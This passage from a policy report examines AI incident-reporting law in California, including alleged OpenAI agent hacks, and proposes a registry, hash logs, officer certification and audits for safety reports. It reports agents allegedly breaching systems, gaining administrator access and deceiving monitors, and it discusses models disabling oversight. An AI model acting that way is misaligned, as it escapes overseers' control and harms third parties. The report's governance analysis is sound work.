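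The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deception, but public accounts in July did not establish whether they had tried to hide their actions. The law excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive. Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to satisfy, because the incident fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

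According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state believed the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. More evidence of deception has emerged since July. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If true, this would strengthen the case on deception but not necessarily on catastrophic risk.

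Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of the rule as well as its narrowness. A developer has to report the details of an incident only if it involved deception or revealed a greater risk, but officials often need those details to judge whether it did. Even for a reportable incident, the developer has to provide little more than a date and a brief summary.

### OpenAI's request and the Carnegie report

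On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

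OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face attack but would apparently exclude an attack on the developer's own systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out that kind of attack too, gaining administrator-level access. The definition would also exclude a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's data, even though that might be a more worrying sign of lost control.

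As Constantin describes it, the request would close part of the gap that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported. It would not change what developers have to publish about a model or fix the vague wording behind the Midas Project's allegations.

Arnold and Llerena would go further, with wider incident categories, regular reports on models that the public cannot use, and agencies with the power to write detailed rules and investigate. They also want a minimum standard for risk assessments, so that a reporting duty does not discourage developers from assessing risks properly. Most of this information would go to officials, but Arnold and Llerena want governments to share it with the public where appropriate.

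*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November, is mainly about how to carry out SB 53. Scott Singer of Carnegie was the lead writer in a large group. They support the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and the government verifies their claims. They call the law a "critical first step" but argue that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents.

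The Carnegie report is relevant to published documents mainly because it raises the question of how detailed safety frameworks should be. If the state expected every framework to specify which assessments a developer will run and what it will publish, the argument over "where appropriate and practicable" would largely disappear. The report also discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves are common in a small field, but readers should know about them when considering how strictly to hold those companies to their own promises.

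### The governor's recommendations

Governor Newsom released the most ambitious proposals on 18 November in "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts. According to his announcement, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), "the state, not companies themselves" would set baseline standards. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

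This would address the problem behind both of the Midas Project's allegations. A developer could still write its own framework, but it could not use loose wording to escape a duty defined by the state. The effect would depend on how the standards were worded, because a state rule requiring developers to assess loss of control "as appropriate" would recreate the dispute over OpenAI's tiers.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives a fuller list of the proposed amendments. The state would license auditors and might assign them to developers, so that companies no longer choose who checks them. An employee of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of 15 days, and disclose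 how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design AI.

Most of these measures would inform the government more than the public. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu Agency, auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. The faster incident reports would also go to government agencies, and current law keeps such reports confidential. The disclosure of computing power might reach the public, but CalMatters does not specify who would receive it.

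The proposed state transparency standards are the most clearly relevant to published safety reports. A rule requiring developers to explain any category of risk they had not assessed would have settled the question about loss of control in the Astra card, regardless of what OpenAI had written in its framework.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were due back on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). Wiblin strongly supports the plan but warns that companies could challenge the new rules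 in court (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' list includes a rule requiring developers to keep published safety reports online or to show what they have changed in them. State transparency standards could include both requirements.

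## How a safety report can be made permanent and checkable

Other fields have mostly solved the problem of keeping documents available and recording every change to them. A developer that edits or removes a safety report often holds the only official copy, so giving someone else a copy on release day would fix much of the problem. Making sure that the report is accurate and complete is much harder, because it requires people with access to the company's models and internal records.

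### A copy outside the developer's control

The simplest reform is a registry, a public collection of safety reports kept by someone other than the developers. A developer would upload its report by the day it released the model. The registry would record the time of the upload and put the file online. The developer could still publish the report on its own website.

Each report would need a fixed identifier, like the DOI on a journal article, that still leads to the document when websites change. Each edition would also need its own number, so that readers could check that they were discussing the same text.

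The registry should collect files rather than web pages, because pages change for trivial reasons. For example, the lists of related articles on OpenAI's pages have changed. Trackers can also misdescribe such changes. When OpenAI updated the web page for its Frontier Governance Framework in September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that the company had removed a link to an article on the Hugging Face incident. But ConductAtlas's own side-by-side comparison shows that link in both versions. The removed link led to an article on data retention.

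A version history would list every edition with its date, the reason for the change and the text added or deleted since the previous edition. In the earlier example, where a developer deleted its model's 62% score on a virology test, anyone could compare the two passages and ask why.

Each edition should also name the version of the model it describes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. A safety report can become misleading in the same way, so the registry should keep it permanently but mark it as superseded when it no longer describes the model on sale.

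Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each known safety hazard a standard identifier, much as security researchers number software flaws. If a prompt injection method had an identifier, a reader could search later reports for it to find out whether the developer had fixed the problem.

The registry could keep the public reports indefinitely, since even a 200-page PDF usually takes up only a few megabytes. A retention period matters more for what the developer keeps, such as the unredacted original and the detailed test records, which can be bulky or dangerous. Illinois' retention period for unredacted audit reports, which is the time a model is deployed plus five years, is a sensible one to copy. It would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because people can keep running them long after the developer has stopped supporting them, so those would need a fixed term.

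A government agency is the obvious choice to run the registry. Two or three libraries should also hold full copies, because governments remove documents too, as the Commerce Department did with its announcement of testing agreements.

### Withdrawing a report without hiding it

Scientific journals have a well-established way to withdraw an article. COPE, an organisation that advises journal editors, tells them in its *Retraction Guidelines* to leave retracted articles in electronic archives and mark them as clearly as possible. The retraction should also appear in any electronic search that finds the article. Readers can then see the original claims and learn that they are unreliable.

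*Amending the Scientific Record*, a guide from the publisher MDPI, says the journal must link its retraction notice to the article and make the notice free to read, objective and factual. But Chescheir, who explained COPE's latest guideline revision in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, complained that notices sometimes state only that the paper has been retracted.

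A rule for safety reports should require any withdrawal notice to include the date, the reason and a link to any replacement. A journal editor can retract an article against its authors' wishes, but an AI developer is both author and publisher, so it would write the notice about itself. The registry should at least add the facts it can check, including whether the developer is still selling the model.

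Some material should not stay public, even for the sake of the record. If a developer discovers that its report includes a useful step in making a pathogen, the registry could black out the passage, note the date and keep the original under seal. But someone other than the developer should have to approve this, because companies might otherwise hide embarrassing results by claiming they are hazardous.

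A prominent notice could also discourage corrections, if a developer would rather leave a mistake than draw attention to it. Journals reduce this problem by distinguishing corrections, for errors that can be fixed, from retractions, for findings that nobody should rely on. A benchmark score that was wrong by a tenth of a point needs only a line in the version history.

### Detecting a changed file

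The registry could publish a cryptographic hash of each report, a code calculated from the file and often 64 characters long, so that anyone could check a copy without reading it. A reader who downloads the PDF a year later calculates its hash and compares it with the published one. If someone has changed 62% to 52%, the two hashes will look completely different. With a good hash function, finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible.

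Anyone who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it, in which case later readers would find that the two match. An append-only log addresses this by linking the hashes of all the reports, so that nobody can change an old entry without affecting the rest.

Such logs already help protect the web. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and a wrongly issued certificate can help an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a public log of certificates that anyone can monitor, and notes that the method would work for any digital data, which includes safety reports.

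Suppose a log holds eight reports, A to H. Its operator calculates a hash for each report, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes, AB, CD, EF and GH. Hashing those in pairs gives ABCD and EFGH, and hashing these two together gives a single hash for the whole log, called the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it with the date.

A reader who has report C can confirm that it is in the log with just three hashes from the operator:

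1. Hash C, then combine the result with the hash of D to get CD.
2. Combine CD with AB to get ABCD.
3. Combine ABCD with EFGH to get the root.

If the answer matches the published root, the reader's copy of C is the one in the log. An altered copy would give the wrong code at the first step and every later one.

Every time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. A log of 1,024 (2¹⁰) reports has ten levels of pairing, so its proof needs ten hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 320 bytes, compared with about 33,000 bytes for a list of every report's hash.

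The reader can also check that the operator has only added reports. Suppose the log held only reports A to D on 1 March, and the reader saved the root, ABCD. By 1 June the log has grown to eight reports. The operator provides EFGH, and the reader combines it with the saved ABCD. If the result matches the June root, the first four reports are the same as they were in March and in the same order. If the operator had altered A, it could not have produced a hash that combines with the saved ABCD to give the June root. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof, and for a log of 1,024 entries it never needs more than 11 hashes.

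This efficiency matters much less for safety reports than for web certificates. If the covered developers filed a few hundred editions a year, the registry could email everyone the full list of hashes. The tree would be more useful if developers also logged individual test records, since there could be many thousands of them. In either case, outsiders provide the protection by keeping the old roots or lists and comparing them with the new ones.

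### The limits of a log

Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator can show different logs to different people. A regulator might see the original report and a journalist the edited one, each with a valid proof. They would discover this only by comparing the roots they had received. The standard does not cover how to do this, and in the meantime it treats each log as a trusted third party. For safety reports, the operator could be required to send every root to several universities and to regulators in other jurisdictions.

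A log with such witnesses proves that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since. It cannot prove that the contents are true or complete, so a developer could log a made-up virology score. The date of the entry also doesn't show when the developer ran its tests, which Google left unclear for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A log also can't reveal a report that nobody submitted. For web certificates, browsers are meant to solve this problem by rejecting any certificate that isn't in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to submit their certificates. Government buyers and cloud platforms could similarly refuse to buy or host a model without a signed receipt from the registry. Government buyers are the better choice, because some of the largest cloud companies also develop models and would be checking themselves or their competitors.

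Hashes can also show whether a developer has changed the unredacted version of its report. On release day, the developer would log a hash of the original and keep the original. If an auditor asked for it two years later, the developer would have to produce a file with the same hash, so it could not rewrite the awkward parts undetected. The registry would not need to store a collection of biological test details that thieves might want.

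Before hashing the original report, the developer would have to add a long random string to it, keep the string secret from the public and give it to the auditor. Otherwise, readers could work out short redactions by guessing. If a plain-text report had a single score blacked out, for example, a reader could fill in every value from 0.0% to 100.0%, hash all 1,001 versions and see which one matched the published hash.

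### Making someone answerable for the contents

The simplest check on a report's truth is a signed statement from a responsible officer. It would be better to ask the officer to certify facts than to certify that a model is safe, which would invite vague language and a constitutional challenge. The officer could state that, to their knowledge, the report lists every test the company ran under its safety framework, gives the results accurately and omits no less favourable result from the same test. A sensible officer would ask the testing team whether this was true before signing.

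Requiring auditors to sign their findings may also help. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to do so. But signers can only vouch for what they know, and a company officer could deliberately avoid learning about problems. The rule would therefore also need to make the officer responsible for making reasonable inquiries.

Third-party evaluators can test some of a report's claims directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least be able to query the system freely. For some questions, evaluators also need a version with the safeguards turned off, to see what the model could do if those safeguards failed. Companies often worry about leaks, so the most sensitive work could be done on company premises or in a secure computing environment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that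 protects both the company and the evaluator during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Evaluators also need to know that they are testing the model the public gets, because otherwise even an honest report could describe a different model. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures, patterns in a model's output that can be used to tell whether two versions are the same.

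An audit tests a model and also examines how the company behaves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
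| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring system |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

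Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels infeasible and hoped AAL-3 would become feasible in early 2027 at best.

The first two levels differ greatly for safety reports. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. An auditor in the virology example might run a separate test and find a worryingly high score, but could miss that the company had already seen one. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads its records of decisions and interviews staff, so the company would find it much harder to hide the 62% score. A $1 million audit would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the state laws.

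The proposal's contributors acknowledge a weakness: if companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor may be lenient to get more work, even when the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They would also have auditors disclose financial ties, require cooling-off periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and answer to an outside body that could revoke their accreditation. Some contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test models and might get more work if audits became common.

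A developer might also refuse to show an auditor something. Brundage and colleagues suggest following financial auditing, where the auditor can draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses without good reason. An auditor could reasonably do the same if a company had lost the unredacted original whose hash it logged.

Employees can catch things that auditors are never shown. For example, a member of the testing team would know if the published score was the best of five attempts. Brundage and colleagues' safeguards against selective disclosure include protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, cash rewards. Rewards might encourage some weak accusations, but a log of test records would help investigators identify these quickly.

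### Clinical trials and the unenforced deadline

A registry for safety reports would look much like the US registry for clinical trials, whose record is discouraging. Under a 2007 act, sponsors of many clinical trials must register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and submit a summary of the results within a year of completion. The first trials covered by the act's detailed rule were due to report in January 2018.

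In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials due to report results by September 2019. Only 40.9% had submitted results on time, and 63.8% had submitted them at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely explanation.

More recent figures are a little better. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the duty, announced that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered had no results on the website. Two weeks earlier, it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers (FDA, 2026). The figure in 2019 was 36.2%, but the two analyses identified covered trials differently, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks.

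The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for every day that results are overdue, but its website showed no such fines in the previous five years, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that a campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to impose them. The agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. It still sends formal noncompliance letters a few at a time, most recently to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

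Some of the lateness is probably innocent. Two lawyers told Al-Faruque that sponsors may not know about the duty, or may forget it while they concentrate on publishing in a journal. A large AI developer with a compliance department could hardly use either excuse.

The registry shows which trials are overdue, so outsiders have been able to monitor sponsors and press them to improve. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, and explains there that it does so because the FDA does not. UAEM used the tracker's data to press 39 sponsors to improve. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). The gain is small and some of it might have happened anyway, so public pressure seems to work slowly on sponsors that have already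 missed a legal deadline.

The law may have achieved something despite the lack of fines. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that had used the American registry and were due to have results by October 2020. Almost none had a legal duty to report there, and nearly 90% had no results on the registry, which is much worse than the trials DeVito and colleagues studied. The law may not explain the whole difference, because companies reported better than universities in the American data and the British researchers may have published elsewhere.

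Regulators seem to do better at getting research completed and published when it is tied to a product they have approved. Drug companies sometimes have to promise further studies as part of an approval. According to RAPS's *Study* (2026), a news report on a JAMA Network Open article, companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned, and the vast majority of the results were public. The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to have the registry's receipt before releasing a model.

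Enforcing a duty on AI developers should also be much easier than policing thousands of trial sponsors, because there are only a handful of companies to watch and journalists notice when they release a model. But at the FDA's maximum penalty, the 23-day delay for Deep Research would have cost OpenAI only $230,000. A daily fine set as a share of revenue and applied automatically would deter delays better.

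Advance registration is the part of the trial system most worth copying. Once a trial is registered, outsiders know that results should follow and can see when they are missing. Safety reports have no equivalent, so a reader who sees seven test results cannot know whether there was an eighth. Developers could deposit a list of their planned dangerous-capability tests before running them. The list would stay sealed until the model's release so that rivals did not learn about it early. Developers could still drop or change a test, but would have to explain why.

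Advance registration also needs some enforcement. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials completed from 2014 to 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, although 69% had results in a journal article. Developers might similarly regard the system card on their own website as the real publication and neglect the official copy, unless they had to deposit that copy before releasing the model.

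### Company accounts and brokers' records

EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is a more encouraging example of a registry. Companies with publicly traded shares file their annual reports there, and anyone can read them for free. If a company corrects a report, it files the amendment as a separate document. The original remains available with its own date, so investors know that the report they read hasn't been changed since.

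A permanent record can still be false. The annual report that Enron, an energy company, filed in 2001 is still on EDGAR. A major auditing firm had approved it, but Enron collapsed before the end of the year after admitting that it had overstated its profits. An AI registry would also preserve misleading system cards, but investigators would at least be able to prove exactly what the developer had claimed.

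After Enron and similar scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify that, to their knowledge, the company's report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. The signed statement for safety reports could work the same way but with lighter penalties, because safety tests are less standardised than accounts and honest experts disagree about them more often.

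The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep many business records for three or six years, even though the public never sees them. Before 2022, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. An amendment that year let them instead use a system that logs the time of every change and deletion, identifies who made it and lets the broker recreate the original. This second option would suit an AI developer's test records, which staff legitimately correct and annotate as they work.

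A retention rule protects only the records that go into the system. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal devices and the firm had not kept the messages. An AI developer could similarly have a flawless archive of test results while its staff decided in a private chat whether a bad result should delay the release. The rule should therefore cover messages about the release decision as well as the test data.

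### A model disclosure rule

Legislators could adopt the clauses below separately. The first five deal with permanence and would cost little, so even a government that doubts catastrophic risk could reasonably support them. In New York, some of them might not need new legislation. The later clauses deal with truth and would cost more, but legislators could limit the audit to the few companies nearest the frontier.

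A name in the last column is the source or older regime that the clause comes from. "Synthesis" means that the clause, or an adaptation of it, combines ideas from several places and that none of the named sources proposes it in this form for safety reports.

| Clause | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer deposits its report in an outside registry before it may release the model | Missing and late reports; a single official copy in the developer's hands | A small registry office | Synthesis, modelled on EDGAR |
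| Each edition has a fixed identifier and names the version of the model | Dead links; confusion over which text or model is meant | Minimal | Synthesis |
| Every edition stays public, with the date, the reason for the change and a redline | Silent edits | A little staff time; old mistakes stay visible | Synthesis, modelled on EDGAR |
| A withdrawn report stays readable with a dated notice; only an outsider may approve hiding hazardous passages | Removal | Review of hazardous passages; embarrassment | COPE for the notice; synthesis for the exception |
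| The registry logs a hash of each edition and sends the root to several independent bodies | Changes by the registry or an intruder | Software and upkeep | Laurie and colleagues for the log; synthesis for the recipients |
| The developer registers its planned dangerous-capability tests in advance, under seal until release | Omission of bad results | Explaining changes of plan | Synthesis, modelled on clinical trials |
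| For each test, the report gives the result, the threshold, the safeguards in use and the release decision | Assurances without evidence | Disputes over redactions | Synthesis, following Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to ask for facts |
| A named officer certifies that the results are accurate and complete, after reasonable inquiry | False or selective reporting that nobody answers for | Legal review; personal risk for the officer | Synthesis, modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley |
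| The developer logs a hash of the unredacted original, and keeps it and the test records for the period of deployment plus five years | Rewriting the evidence after a dispute begins | Secure storage | Synthesis, using Illinois' period for audit reports and the brokers' rule on changes |
| The most advanced developers undergo an audit at AAL-2 or above, and the auditor publishes the level | Cherry-picked results; rules that exist only on paper | $1 million or more per audit | Brundage and colleagues; synthesis for making it compulsory |
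| The registry assigns auditors and pays them from a levy on developers | Auditors who fear losing a client | Administration; less choice for developers | Synthesis, drawing on the governor's proposal to assign auditors |
| Employees and contractors have a protected way to report false or missing results | Concealment that an auditor would miss | Investigating mistaken complaints | Brundage and colleagues |
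| The registry lists overdue reports publicly, and a daily fine based on revenue starts automatically | Deadlines that nobody enforces | An appeals process | Synthesis, in response to the clinical-trial record |
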